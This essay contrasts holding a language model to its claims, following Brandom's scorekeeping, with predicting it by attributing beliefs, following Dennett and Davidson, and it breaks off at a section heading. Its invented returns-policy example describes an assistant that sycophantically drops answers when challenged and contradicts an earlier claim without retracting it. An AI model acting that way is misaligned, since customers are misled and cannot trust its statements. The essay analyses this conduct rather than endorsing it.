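# Holding language models to commitments and predicting them by attributing beliefs

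## Holding a language model to what it says, and forecasting what it will do

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Most people meet one as an assistant that answers questions in a chat window, and they describe it as they would a person, saying that it thinks the museum opens at ten or believes its code is correct. Sometimes they are recording a claim, which others can then hold the model to. At other times they are using the supposed belief to forecast the model's behavior, since it sums up many things the model will probably say and do. Philosophers developed both ideas with human beings in mind. The two rarely need separating in everyday dealings with people, because people who sincerely claim something mostly act as if it were true.

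### The returns policy

This case and its numbers are invented. An online shop runs an assistant built on a language model. A customer asks how long she has to return a coat, and the assistant tells her that the shop accepts returns for 90 days. A tester at the shop later puts her question, word for word, to the same assistant in 100 fresh conversations. The assistant answers 90 days in 70 of them and 30 days in the other 30. The tester then asks "are you sure?", and the assistant drops the 90-day answer in 28 of the 70 conversations where it had given it (40%). The case does not specify which answer matches the shop's written policy.

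A forecaster who studies these results writes down probabilities:

- The first answer is 90 days: 0.70.
- The first answer is 30 days: 0.30.
- The assistant answers 90 days and drops it after "are you sure?": 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28.
- The assistant answers 90 days and keeps to it after "are you sure?": 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42.

So a customer who always double-checks has a 42% chance of hearing 90 days and then hearing it confirmed. These figures are rough estimates because they come from only a hundred conversations. The true rate behind the 70% could easily be anywhere from 61% to 79%, and a careful forecaster notes that margin too.

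He also wants to know what the assistant will do. Suppose it can print return labels. Will it print one for a coat that the customer bought 60 days ago? The 100 conversations contain no evidence on that, so the forecaster may base a prediction on what the assistant believes. If it believes the limit is 90 days and wants to help customers who are within the limit, it will print the label. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the *intentional stance*, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The belief is a shaky basis for the prediction because the evidence for it is split 70–30, but it allows a prediction about a case that the tester never tried.

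A scorekeeper, who may be the customer herself, instead records that the assistant has claimed in this conversation that the shop accepts returns for 90 days. She assigns the claim no probability and records nothing about the other hundred conversations. She can add what follows from the claim, for instance that a coat bought 60 days ago can still be returned. In *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning*, Brandom makes the general point that a commitment brings with it further commitments and rules out others. This one rules out a 30-day limit, among other things. Once she has asked "are you sure?", she also records that the assistant owes her a defence, such as pointing to the shop's policy page, or a retraction.

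The scorekeeper treats "are you sure?" as a challenge that changes the assistant's obligations, while the forecaster treats it as an input after which the assistant keeps a 90-day answer 60% of the time.

### Why one question gets two answers

The split between 90 and 30 days comes from the way a language model produces text. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) describes a language model as a mathematical model of the distribution of *tokens* in human writing, where a token is a word, part of a word or a single character. For example, the most likely continuation of "Twinkle twinkle" is "little star". At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software around the model usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, which is called *sampling*. It then adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer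 text.

In the invented shop, after the words "we accept returns for", the model might assign a probability of 0.70 to "90" and 0.30 to "30", and one random draw then settles the answer for that conversation. If the shop's engineers set the software to always choose the most likely token, nearly all of the 100 conversations would give 90 days. The forecaster would have to rewrite his sheet, but the customer's page would stay the same because it never depended on how often the assistant gives that answer in other conversations.

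A model's *context* is the text it has as input at a given moment. It holds the conversation so far and usually some text that the customer never sees. In Shanahan's example, a hidden opening passage introduces a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable AI agent and gives a few sample questions and answers. The software then adds the real user's question at the end. A shop would use this space for its name, a tone of voice and perhaps its returns policy. The assistant's own replies also join the context, so an answer of 90 days early in a conversation affects the probabilities of everything after it. A new conversation starts without that answer. An *instance* is one running conversation with its own text history. The tester's 100 instances all run on the same model, but none has another's text in its context.

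Models now behave like assistants mainly because of further training, rather than a hidden passage. After the first round of learning from general text, developers train the model on examples of good replies and on people's ratings of its replies. This makes a courteous answer to a question much more probable than, say, a page of film dialogue. Shanahan holds that the basic description still applies, since the system still generates likely continuations, though the training has changed which ones are likely. One unwelcome change is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to shift its answers toward what the user seems to want, which may explain the 40% in the example. The 40% could also arise because "are you sure?" often comes just before a correction in human writing.

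### Expecting that, and expecting of

The verb "expect" covers both attitudes. To have a *predictive expectation* is to expect that someone or something will do a thing, and to have a *normative expectation* is to expect it of them. *The Ethics of Expectations* (Basu 2023) separates the two by example. A teacher can sensibly say "I expect students to do the reading, but I don't believe they will", and plan the lesson accordingly. Nobody can sensibly say the same about tomorrow's rain, because to expect rain is to predict it, and denying the belief takes the prediction back. The difference does not depend on tense, since predictive expectations can also concern the past. Someone who sees a wet driveway, for example, expects that it rained last night.

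The same two frames apply to the shop's assistant. It makes sense to say "I expect the assistant to give every customer the same answer, but I don't believe it will," and after the 100 conversations, the shop's manager should say exactly that.

Basu takes up a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a shopper carries a list of things to buy while a detective follows and lists what the shopper puts in the cart. If the cart doesn't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in the shopping. If it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list, and the detective has to correct it. A forecast of what a language model will do is like the detective's list, so if the model does something else, the forecaster has to correct the forecast.

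The customer's page is like the shopper's list in that a mismatch does not count against it. Unlike the list, though, it does not express what its writer wants. Basu notices a similar gap in the example of the students, who have no reason to care what the teacher happens to desire, so the expectation must rest on more than a wish. In the shop, it fairly clearly rests on what the assistant said. The customer wrote 90 days because the assistant said 90 days, and would have written the same while hoping for 365.

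Now let the assistant fail. In one conversation it has answered 90 days and kept to that answer when the customer asked whether it was sure. On the sixtieth day she returns to the same conversation and asks for a label. The assistant refuses because, it says, the limit is 30 days, and it makes no mention of what it said before. The forecaster had predicted a label from the belief in a 90-day limit. He now revises the attribution: he may cross the belief out, or replace it with something clumsier, such as a disposition to answer 90 days in conversation and to apply 30 when a label is at stake. Either way the error was his. The customer leaves the 90-day claim where it was and adds a fault beside it, because the assistant has asserted something that its standing claim rules out and has withdrawn nothing. *When the system does otherwise, the forecaster revises the attribution, while the scorekeeper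 keeps it and charges a fault.*

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann drew the same contrast in *Are There Still Indispensable Norms in Our Society?* (2008), a lecture on law and the prohibition of torture. He proposed defining norms as expectations that people keep even when behaviour goes against them, and he called the underlying distinction one between learning and not learning. On his account, someone who says what another person ought to do claims the right to refuse to learn from that person's failure to do it.

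"Not learning" can mislead if one applies it to the whole person. The customer whose label the assistant has refused learns to take a screenshot next time, and she may phone the shop. But she doesn't treat the refusal as evidence that the assistant never made the claim. One person can keep track of both what the assistant has claimed and what it is likely to do, and anyone who depends on such an assistant would be wise to do so.

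The test also depends on what counts as doing otherwise. One answer of 30 days doesn't show that a forecaster who wrote 0.70 was wrong, since he expected that answer about three times in ten. A run of results could show it. If only 40 of the next 100 conversations gave 90 days, chance would be a poor explanation. The scorekeeper's record can change too. In the 28 conversations where the assistant drops its answer after "are you sure?", it may openly retract the claim by saying that it was wrong and that the limit is 30 days. She then removes the claim from her record, along with the obligation that her question created. If the assistant only fails to act on the claim, the claim stays on her record.

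The distinction between predicting and demanding becomes less clear after a long run of failures. A teacher whose classes have not done the reading for ten years may stop demanding it of them, and it would be odd to call this simply a confusion of the two. What people can be relied on to do seems to have some bearing on what it is fair to ask of them. But a normative expectation takes years of failure to wear away, whereas a good forecaster would revise a prediction after two bad months.

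Shanahan's watch example shows the predictive attitude without the normative one. People say that their watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, and he writes that the remark is harmless because nobody takes it seriously enough to ask the watch to get it right next time. Users of chat assistants routinely make such requests, and they have a practical reason to, since the request enters the context and can change the next answer. But that reason concerns only what the assistant is likely to do, and it does not establish that the assistant can be at fault.

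*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio 2026) applies Brandom's account of language to conversations with language models and concludes that all the normative activity in them belongs to the human participants. A model's output can circulate, and people can rely on it, without the model undertaking any commitment. Fenoglio argues that to undertake a commitment, a speaker must stand within a practice in which others can challenge and sanction it, and must bear the consequences of losing its entitlement to speak. This condition concerns the speaker's position in the practice, and Fenoglio says explicitly that no behavioural evidence could show that a system meets it.

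If Fenoglio is right, the customer's page has the wrong name at the top, and perhaps the shop must answer for the 90-day limit. The entries below the name still hold, because she was given a 90-day limit, which has the same consequences as before and is still incompatible with a limit of 30. The argument doesn't affect the forecaster's sheet, because the assistant gives 90 days seven times in ten whether or not it has any standing in a human practice.

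### Where the two ideas come from

The idea of holding speakers to their commitments descends from Wilfrid Sellars, who held that to call something knowledge is to place it in a "logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than to describe it. Robert Brandom built on Sellars an account of language as a practice in which speakers keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements. The idea of predicting speakers by attributing beliefs descends from W. V. Quine, who asked how one could translate a wholly unknown language from its speakers' behaviour and concluded that incompatible translation manuals would fit that behaviour equally well. Donald Davidson added that an interpreter must assign beliefs, desires and meanings together, and he took a speaker's words to mean whatever the best overall interpretation makes them mean. Dennett made prediction central. Such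 views are called *interpretationism*, and they hold that to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour is well explained by attributing them. The attribution must improve our understanding. In his lecture notes, *Week 12 Notes* (2018), Brandom remarks that one could credit a table with a desire to sit still, but would understand the table no better for it. He also agrees there with Quine and Davidson that fluent conversation is the measure of understanding, and he separates a predictive and a normative sense of explaining someone by their beliefs and desires. He says that getting from the normative sense to a prediction requires a substantive assumption that the person is rational.

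The shop's assistant casts doubt on that assumption, because it made a clear claim but drops it four times in ten when someone asks about it. So when a person says that the model thinks returns run for 90 days, are they recording a claim or making a forecast? Can either be reduced to the other, and does the evidence about language models show that one can be correct when the other is not?

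## Commitments, entitlements and the score kept of them

The customer's page in the returns case follows a model that Brandom set out in the third chapter of *Making It Explicit* (1994). He treats conversation as a game in which every player keeps score on every other. As MacFarlane describes the simplest version in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism* (2009), a player's score is a list of the claims he is committed to, with a star beside each claim he is also entitled to. Whenever a player asserts something, challenges another player or retracts a claim, somebody's list or stars change.

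### Two statuses and three attitudes

Brandom likens commitment to obligation and entitlement to permission. Someone who has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday is committed to turning up, and someone who has bought a ticket is entitled to board the train. A speaker can have one status without the other. A witness who swears that the getaway car was green, though he never saw it, is committed to the claim without being entitled to it, and players in Brandom's game may penalise this combination.

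On this account, a status exists because people treat one another as having it. To *attribute* a commitment is to take someone to have it. To *acknowledge* a commitment is to accept it as one's own, usually by saying so or acting on it. To *undertake* a commitment is to do something that entitles other people to attribute it. A person can undertake a commitment without acknowledging it. Brandom's example is an eighteenth-century man who accepted a shilling from a recruiting officer. Taking the coin counted as enlisting, and the army could punish him for failing to serve, whatever he believed the coin was for.

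The assistant's sentence about 90 days works like the shilling. It entitles the customer to write the claim down, and she doesn't need to find out first whether anything in the model corresponds to accepting it. (She does assume that the assistant can have a page at all, which Fenoglio denies.)

### Three relations between claims

A scorekeeper also needs to know how one entry affects the others. Brandom defines three relations for this purpose, all of them in terms of the two statuses:

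- An inference is *commitment-preserving* if commitment to the premise counts as commitment to the conclusion. Whoever claims that the shop accepts returns for 90 days is committed to the claim that it accepts them on day 60.
- An inference is *entitlement-preserving* if entitlement to the premise counts as entitlement to the conclusion, unless something defeats it. Someone entitled to say that the shop's returns page gives 90 days is normally entitled to say that the limit is 90 days, though the page may be out of date.
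- Two claims are *incompatible* if commitment to one removes entitlement to the other, as with a 90-day and a 30-day limit.

A speaker can be committed to two incompatible claims. People often contradict themselves, so the score has to be able to record both commitments.

Brandom also wants these relations to explain what claims mean. On his view, called *inferentialism*, understanding a claim means knowing what follows from it, what would support it and what it rules out. Someone who can repeat "we accept returns for 90 days" but doesn't know whether it covers day 60 has not understood the sentence.

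### Default entitlement and challenge

Brandom lets speakers start out entitled to their claims and lose that entitlement when someone appropriately challenges them. If speakers had to defend every claim before it counted, and could defend it only by making further claims, nobody could ever begin. A speaker can say "there have been black dogs" in conversation without first arguing for it. MacFarlane explains that a challenged speaker can regain entitlement by deferring to somebody else or by asserting something that supports the claim.

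The clearest kind of appropriate challenge is an assertion incompatible with the claim, which commits the challenger to a claim of her own that others can question. A bare "are you sure?" gives no reason for doubt, so a strict scorekeeper could decide that it removes no entitlement. The customer counts it as a challenge, which seems fair, since a wrong answer could cost her the price of a coat.

### A scorecard for the returns conversation

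The table follows the conversation in which the assistant keeps to its 90-day answer and later refuses a label, with a retraction added at the end. The customer keeps the score. Italics mark claims that the assistant has never stated.

| Turn | What happens | Claims on the assistant's list | Claims with a star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant answers that the shop accepts returns for 90 days. | The limit is 90 days. *She can return the coat on day 60.* | Both |
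| 2 | The customer asks, "Are you sure?" | No change | None |
| 3 | The assistant says yes, because the shop's returns page gives 90 days. | Adds: the page gives 90 days. | All three |
| 4 | On day 60 she asks for a label. The assistant refuses and says that the limit is 30 days. | Adds: the limit is 30 days. *She cannot return the coat on day 60.* | Only the claim about the page |
| 5 | She quotes the earlier answer. The assistant says that it was wrong and that the limit is 30 days. | Drops the 90-day limit and the right to return the coat on day 60. Keeps the other three. | All three |

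The claim about day 60 is on the list from the first turn, before anyone has mentioned that day. So are endlessly many others, such as claims about a green coat on day 37 and a blue one on day 38. The model will almost certainly never produce most of these sentences. MacFarlane uses these endless consequences to show that commitment to a claim can't be a commitment to assert everything that follows from it. Nobody could assert all of it, and, as the philosopher Paul Grice pointed out, a good speaker often leaves the obvious unsaid.

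The assistant can be committed to these consequences without being disposed to agree with them when somebody asks. In turn 4 the customer more or less asks, and the assistant tells her the opposite. Her entry for turn 1 still stands, so on day 60 the assistant is committed to a claim that it is disposed to deny.

Turn 4 also raises a difficulty about the stars. The table follows MacFarlane's reading, on which a speaker with two incompatible commitments loses entitlement to both. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, thinks this can't be what Brandom intends, because Brandom allows that such a speaker may still be entitled to one of them. Laurier proposes that only a claim to which the speaker is entitled can remove entitlement to another. The difference would matter to the customer if the returns page supported the assistant's 90-day answer and nothing supported its refusal. The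 90-day claim would then keep its star on Laurier's reading but lose it on MacFarlane's, where a careless remark can remove entitlement to a well-supported claim made weeks earlier. Laurier's version is closer to how people argue, since a speaker who says something groundless doesn't usually lose his good reasons for what he said before.

The retraction in turn 5 removes the 90-day limit from the list, along with everything that was there only because of it. The 30-day claim can then recover its default entitlement. But the assistant has not withdrawn its statement that the returns page gives 90 days, and a careful customer would ask about that next.

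### Why no two scores need agree

Each person keeping score in a conversation keeps a separate score, unlike in baseball, where there is one official score. These scores differ because each scorekeeper relies on her own view of what follows from what. In MacFarlane's example, Tom asserts that boysenberries are red. Jill thinks that whatever is red is coloured, so she adds "boysenberries are coloured" to Tom's commitments. If she also thinks that being red is a good reason to believe they are edible, she will credit Tom with entitlement to that claim, whether or not he sees any connection. MacFarlane finds this troubling because a speaker can end up entitled to a claim without having any grounds he would recognise.

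Suppose the customer bought her coat in a sale. The shop's manager assumes that "we accept returns" excludes sale items, but the customer has never heard of such a rule. She records that the assistant is committed to taking the coat back, and he doesn't. Neither has made a mistake in keeping score. No third record exists to settle the matter, so they have to argue about what the assistant's sentence commits a speaker to.

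Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, kept a score of this kind on a real conversation. In November 2025 Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and listed four commitments in the reply:

- Adults should in general be free to choose their relationships and technologies.
- AI companions can give isolated people "genuine comfort".
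- They carry real risks, such as psychological dependency.
- A ban would be disproportionate, and regulation is the right response.

Muhammad then told the model to reconsider in harsher terms, such as "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". It adopted the terms and called the targeting a serious risk, but still opposed a ban, arguing that societies regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. Muhammad counts this as a failure because talk of exploitation usually supports a ban, and the model never explained why it didn't here. That verdict depends on the scorekeeper. Someone who thinks that casinos exploit their customers but should stay legal would not take exploitation to imply a ban, and would find the model's position acceptable.

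The last prompt stipulated that long-term studies had found more social withdrawal and worse mental health among users. The model agreed that such evidence would contradict the benefits it had described and weaken the case against bans, but it never said that its claim about comfort was false. Muhammad concludes that the model described retracting the claim without actually retracting it. This criticism has some force, but the studies were imaginary, and a speaker who answers a supposition with "if that were so, I would have to reconsider" has arguably handled his commitments properly. The claim about comfort can stay on the model's list of commitments until somebody produces real studies. The exercise covers a single conversation, so it is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about how models handle objections in general.

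### Penalties that change only what is permitted

The score matters only if it has consequences, and Brandom begins by explaining the attribution of a commitment as a readiness to impose sanctions. An example in his first chapter is meant to show that this is not simply a theory of how punishment shapes behaviour. He imagines a community in which nobody may enter a certain hut without showing a leaf from a sacred tree. The others might beat an intruder with sticks, or they might withdraw his permission to attend the weekly festival.

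The beating hurts, and it may well make the intruder less likely to try again. Being barred from the festival is a different sort of penalty because it only changes what he is permitted to do. If he dislikes festivals, it may not deter him from entering the hut again. If he goes to the festival anyway, he has broken a second rule, and the community can take away another permission. The penalty takes effect when he loses the permission, whatever he does afterwards.

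Something similar happens to the assistant in turn 4. Before the refusal, the customer could tell a friend that the shop accepts returns for 90 days and, if the friend doubted it, refer him to the assistant. Afterwards she can't properly do that. The assistant has lost a kind of authority, but the probabilities inside the model haven't changed, so the next customer who opens a fresh conversation still has a 70% chance of hearing "90 days". Developers who mark such answers down in training do change those probabilities, and their penalty resembles the sticks.

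The score must still affect how somebody acts, or a community with the rule about the hut would be no different from one without it. The response can come from the scorekeepers, such as whoever stands at the entrance to the festival. Brandom adds that the response can't simply be whatever they regularly do, because people can regularly get a rule wrong.

### What it is for one program to inform another

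Software engineers faced a practical version of the choice between beliefs and commitments in the 1990s, when they began to build programs that exchanged messages with programs written by other people. They needed a definition of what a program does when it informs another of something. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, defined it by what the sender believes. With *s* for the sender, *r* for the receiver and *p* for the message's content, its definition of "inform" has two parts:

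- Condition for sending: B(s, p) ∧ ¬B(s, Bif(r, p) ∨ Uif(r, p))
- Intended effect: B(r, p)

B(s, p) means that the sender believes *p*. Bif(r, p) means that the receiver already believes either *p* or its negation, and Uif(r, p) means that the receiver is unsure but leans one way. A program may send the message only if it believes *p* and does not believe that the receiver already has a view on *p*. The aim is for the receiver to believe *p*.

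The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that nobody outside a program could check whether it obeyed such a rule. An auditor can read the messages, but to find out whether the sender believed them he would have to look inside the program and know what to count as a belief there. Singh proposed to define messages by the public commitments they create. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, developed the idea into a general account of commitments between programs, including the operations by which they change and the difference between explicit and implicit ones. In his notation, C(s, r, G, p) means that *s* is committed to *r*, within a group G, that *p* holds. Informing then becomes:

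- inform(s, r, p) creates C(s, r, G, p)

An observer can apply this definition using only a log of the messages. If the shop's assistant tells a warehouse program that the limit is 90 days and an hour later says it is 30, without retracting the first statement, the observer can see the conflict in the log. Under the FIPA definition, the observer can't tell from the same log whether the assistant broke the rule the first time, the second time or not at all, since it might have changed its mind.

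A lying program and an honest one create the same commitment when they send the same message. Only the FIPA definition distinguishes them, and an outsider can't apply it. C(s, r, G, p) also doesn't record the program's grounds for what it said. A program that guessed is as committed as one that looked the answer up, so a scorekeeper needs a separate entry for entitlement to track which of them deserved to be believed.

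### Measuring claims that outrun their grounds

Entitlement is harder to judge from a transcript. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, tries to detect missing entitlement from the style of a text. The idea comes partly from Brandom. If a writer states a claim more strongly than his grounds allow, readers will use it as a premise, and he will probably never have to answer for what they conclude.

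Bakhshi compared 225 argumentative texts totaling about 600,000 tokens. Experts wrote 75 and non-experts wrote 75, all before November 2022 so that no chatbot could have helped. Four language models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) wrote the other 75 on questions taken from the experts' essays. The models had instructions to write 1,500 words, take a clear position, include a counterargument and be honest about uncertainty.

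An automated annotator, itself a language model, then went through each text and marked three kinds of feature. One was rhetorical devices, such as a run of three parallel phrases or a question asked for effect. Another was genuine markers of uncertainty or evidence, such as "may" or "some studies suggest". The last was what Bakhshi calls performed hesitancy, meaning phrases that sound cautious without limiting the claim. Bakhshi combines the three into a score for each text:

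divergence = (rhetorical devices per sentence × performed hesitancy per sentence) ÷ (genuine markers per sentence + 1)

The main averages came out as follows.

| Measure | Human experts | Human non-experts | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Performed hesitancy per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Genuine markers per sentence | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
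| Runs of three per text | 3.73 | 4.87 | 7.13 |
| Rhetorical questions per text | 5.55 | 5.11 | 2.28 |

The models' divergence is nearly twice the experts', a difference of 0.68 standard deviations. Bakhshi found no significant differences among the four models. He suspects that ordinary model output would score worse, because these models had instructions to be honest about uncertainty.

The figures show that the models' essays had a recognisable manner. They are much weaker evidence about entitlement, because the formula multiplies by performed hesitancy, and a text with none therefore scores zero however extravagant it is. Bakhshi illustrates overclaiming with a sentence asserting that sleep deprivation, "without question", impairs attention, corrupts memory and destroys the capacity to retain learning. Bakhshi describes that sentence as containing a run of three, a flat assertion and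 a rising climax, but no performed hesitancy, so a whole essay in that style would score zero.

The genuine markers barely affect the result. On the group averages, the formula divides by 1.283 for experts and 1.242 for models, a difference of about 3%, so nearly all of the gap comes from the ornament and the empty caution.

A more basic problem is that nobody checked whether the claims had grounds. "We accept returns for 90 days" contains no rhetoric or hesitancy, so it scores zero whether the assistant took it from the policy page or made it up. A careful hedge in front of an invented study would count as genuine. Bakhshi acknowledges that the method measures surface wording and that no human coders checked the automated annotation. A test closer to Brandom's idea would be to challenge each claim and check whether the speaker could give relevant support.

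### Is a commitment a norm at all?

All of this assumes that commitment is a normative notion, something like an obligation, which Laurier doubts. Anyone obliged to do something is also permitted to do it, but a speaker can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it, as the witness to the getaway car was. So commitment and entitlement can't simply be obligation and permission. Laurier also questions what reason a commitment gives someone to act. A man who has announced that he will kill his neighbour may be committed to doing it, but he has no reason to do it in the sense that people have reason to do what they are entitled to do.

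Laurier also has a more basic objection to Brandom, who wants to explain why one claim entails another by saying that nobody can be committed to the first without being committed to the second. Laurier replies that a norm has to be something a person could violate. The assistant can't violate this one, because once it has asserted the 90-day limit it is committed to day 60, though it can fail to acknowledge that commitment. Laurier concludes that the normative relation holds between a commitment and the acknowledgement of another, or between two acknowledgements, and it is then hard to see what the status of being committed helps explain. He would start instead from the idea that it is irrational to accept that the sky is red while refusing to accept that it is not blue.

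The best reply, MacFarlane's reading of Brandom, partly concedes the point, since a commitment is not an obligation to do anything in particular. Following Brandom, MacFarlane compares it with a strike in baseball, which is neither a duty nor a permission. One understands a strike by learning which events count as strikes, how they alter the score and what a batter must do after three of them. MacFarlane imagines players who write claims in the red and yellow columns of a notebook and never use the words "commitment" and "entitlement". They would still be playing Brandom's game, because a claim in the red column that is missing from the yellow one would still be grounds for sanction. Alireza Kazemi likewise argues that commitments are normative but distinct from obligations.

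The reply then applies the norm to the scorekeeper instead of the speaker. To say that the 90-day claim commits the assistant to the day-60 claim is to say that anyone who records the first *ought* to record the second. A customer who leaves out the second has made a mistake, and so has a manager who keeps crediting the assistant with a claim it has retracted. People can break these rules, as Laurier asked.

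The status also covers cases that acknowledgement can't. When the customer arrives on day 60, the assistant has never acknowledged that she can return the coat, but she can still hold it to that. Laurier notices that remote consequences are awkward for his proposal, since it isn't clear that a speaker must acknowledge what follows from a commitment he doesn't know he has. His proposal has a further problem with language models. Acknowledging, as he understands it, is an intentional act, so the customer would have to decide whether the assistant performs such acts before she could keep any score, whereas on Brandom's version she needs only what it said.

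Laurier has a stronger argument about reasons that count against a claim without ruling it out. In turn 5 the assistant still says that the returns page gives a limit of 90 days, which counts against its new claim that the limit is 30. The two claims are compatible, since the page may be wrong, so none of Brandom's three relations records the tension. Laurier would add a relation in which one claim gives a speaker some reason to refrain from another, and this would improve the page on which the customer keeps score.

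MacFarlane leaves open how to explain entitlement to a claim. On Brandom's account, to take someone to be committed to a claim is to take oneself to be entitled to sanction him *unless he is entitled to the claim*. Since this account of commitment already relies on entitlement to a claim, explaining that entitlement in terms of commitment would be circular. The gap threatens Brandom's larger ambition of explaining meaning entirely through what people do. The customer can manage without a solution, because people can judge whether someone is entitled to a claim without a theory of entitlement.

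## Attributing beliefs in order to predict

The forecaster in the returns case wants to predict what the assistant will do next, and doesn't keep track of who is entitled to what. Attributing beliefs to the assistant is only one way to make that prediction. Dennett's "Intentional Systems" (1971) describes the alternatives, using a chess-playing computer as its main example.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

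In principle, an opponent could work out the computer's next move from the physics of its circuits, but the calculation would be hopelessly long for a whole game. Dennett calls this approach the *physical stance*. A programmer could read the code and work out what it does with the position on the board. This is the *design stance*, which assumes that the machine works as its designers intended. People take it when they set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. Most opponents ask which move would be best and expect the computer to make it. They are taking the intentional stance, which works even if they don't know how the program finds its moves.

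Dennett gave the procedure in steps in "True Believers" (1981):

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will do what those beliefs and desires recommend.

For the shop's assistant on day 60, these steps lead to the label the forecaster predicted, because an assistant with its own 90-day answer in its context ought to believe that the coat qualifies. After the assistant refuses, the forecaster can look for something else in the context that would give it a different belief, or he can stop assuming it is rational about this and examine how the software works.

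The procedure depends on the *rationality assumption* that a system mostly believes and does what its situation and other attitudes give it reason to. Whether the "ought" in these steps is the same as the scorekeeper's "ought" is a separate question.

### What makes an attribution a good one

Almost anything can pass for a rational agent if the standard is low enough. Dennett's example is a lectern that wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world, and Brandom's is a table that wants to sit still. Neither attribution is useful, because a useful one must let a forecaster predict things that would be harder to predict from the physical or the design stance.

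Dennett argues that this gain isn't only a matter of human ignorance. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they foresee the exact motions of his fingers and vocal cords. They could still fail to notice that different motions might have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Saying that the broker wants the shares captures what all those possible orders have in common. The same holds for the assistant, which can tell a customer "90 days", "ninety days" or "about three months". The model gives each wording its own probability, and saying that it believes the limit is 90 days captures what the wordings have in common.

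"Real Patterns" (1991) deals with attributions that fit only roughly. Dennett prints the same pattern of black and white bars several times, each time with a different share of the dots flipped at random, from 1% up to 50%. He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every dot. At 1% noise, one can describe the bars and list the few exceptions, but at 50% there is no pattern.

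Information theory gives a measure of this. If a share *p* of the items departs from the pattern at random, the shortest record of *n* yes-or-no items takes on average *n* × H(*p*) yes-or-no digits, where

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

For 100 dots, that comes to about 8 digits at 1% noise, 81 at 25% and 100 at 50%. Describing the assistant's first answers as "90 days" with 30% exceptions takes about 88 digits per 100 answers, so the belief describes a real but faint pattern in them.

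Dennett also allows more than one good attribution, because the patterns can be faint. One forecaster may say that the assistant believes in a 90-day limit and sometimes slips. Another may say that it believes in a 30-day limit and likes to give customers good news. The two forecasters will be wrong about different conversations, and one description may be simpler while the other has fewer exceptions. No rule settles how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Further tests will often favour one description, but Dennett accepts that they may not. Two attributions could then differ substantially, even in what they predict, with no deeper fact about which gives the system's real beliefs.

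### Davidson's two unknowns

A forecaster who reads "we accept returns for 90 days" assumes he knows what the words mean, but Davidson didn't make that assumption about listeners. In one of his examples, a ketch sails past and a companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are both two-masted sailing boats, but they differ in the position of the rear mast. The companion may have misjudged that position, or he may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. His remark depends on both what he believes and what he means by "yawl," and the listener can observe neither.

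In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson considers an interpreter who starts with no knowledge of the speaker's language. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts as true and in what circumstances, such as "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby. To get further, the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right about his surroundings and mostly consistent. This is the *principle of charity*. With beliefs held roughly fixed, the interpreter can work out meanings, then use them to identify the speaker's mistakes. One sentence is weak evidence, so the interpreter keeps adjusting beliefs and meanings together as he observes more sentences.

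The forecaster may have missed a charitable reading of the assistant. Perhaps the shop gives refunds for 30 days and store credit for 90, and the assistant uses "returns" sometimes for one and sometimes for the other. Its two answers would then be compatible, and it would have one set of beliefs but use the word inconsistently. A tester could check by asking "30 days for what?" If the assistant mentions refunds every time, the charitable reading is probably right. If it mentions refunds, exchanges and sale items at random, its answers don't support any consistent reading.

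Davidson also accepted that several interpretations could fit a speaker equally well, and compared them to temperatures in Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett's view is more radical because he allows that equally good interpretations can lead to different predictions, whereas switching between temperature scales changes no prediction.

### From a method to an account of belief

In 1971 Dennett treated adopting the intentional stance toward a chess computer as a practical decision, to be judged by whether it worked, and didn't claim that the computer really had beliefs. Ten years later he proposed that being a true believer *is* being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts "reliably and voluminously". This turns a method of prediction into interpretationism, a theory of what belief is.

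Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, state the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it is rational and has them. Roughly, they count a hypothesis as explaining behaviour well if it is simple enough and makes accurate enough predictions in a wide enough range of possible circumstances. A desire to reach the ground is no simpler an explanation of a falling apple than gravity, and it predicts less accurately. One could explain why somebody bought a coffee by describing her cells, but a desire for coffee is a far simpler explanation and nearly as accurate.

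Many philosophers think this makes beliefs too easy to have. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that the view credits artificial systems with mental states they don't have. The computer scientist John McCarthy, whom Lederman and Mahowald quote, thought it legitimate, though not very useful, to attribute beliefs even to thermostats. An interpretationist can avoid attributing beliefs to thermostats by requiring that the attribution improve prediction, since anyone can predict a thermostat from its design. That requirement won't exclude language models, because knowing how one works gives very little idea of what it will say about a coat.

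### The argument from new names

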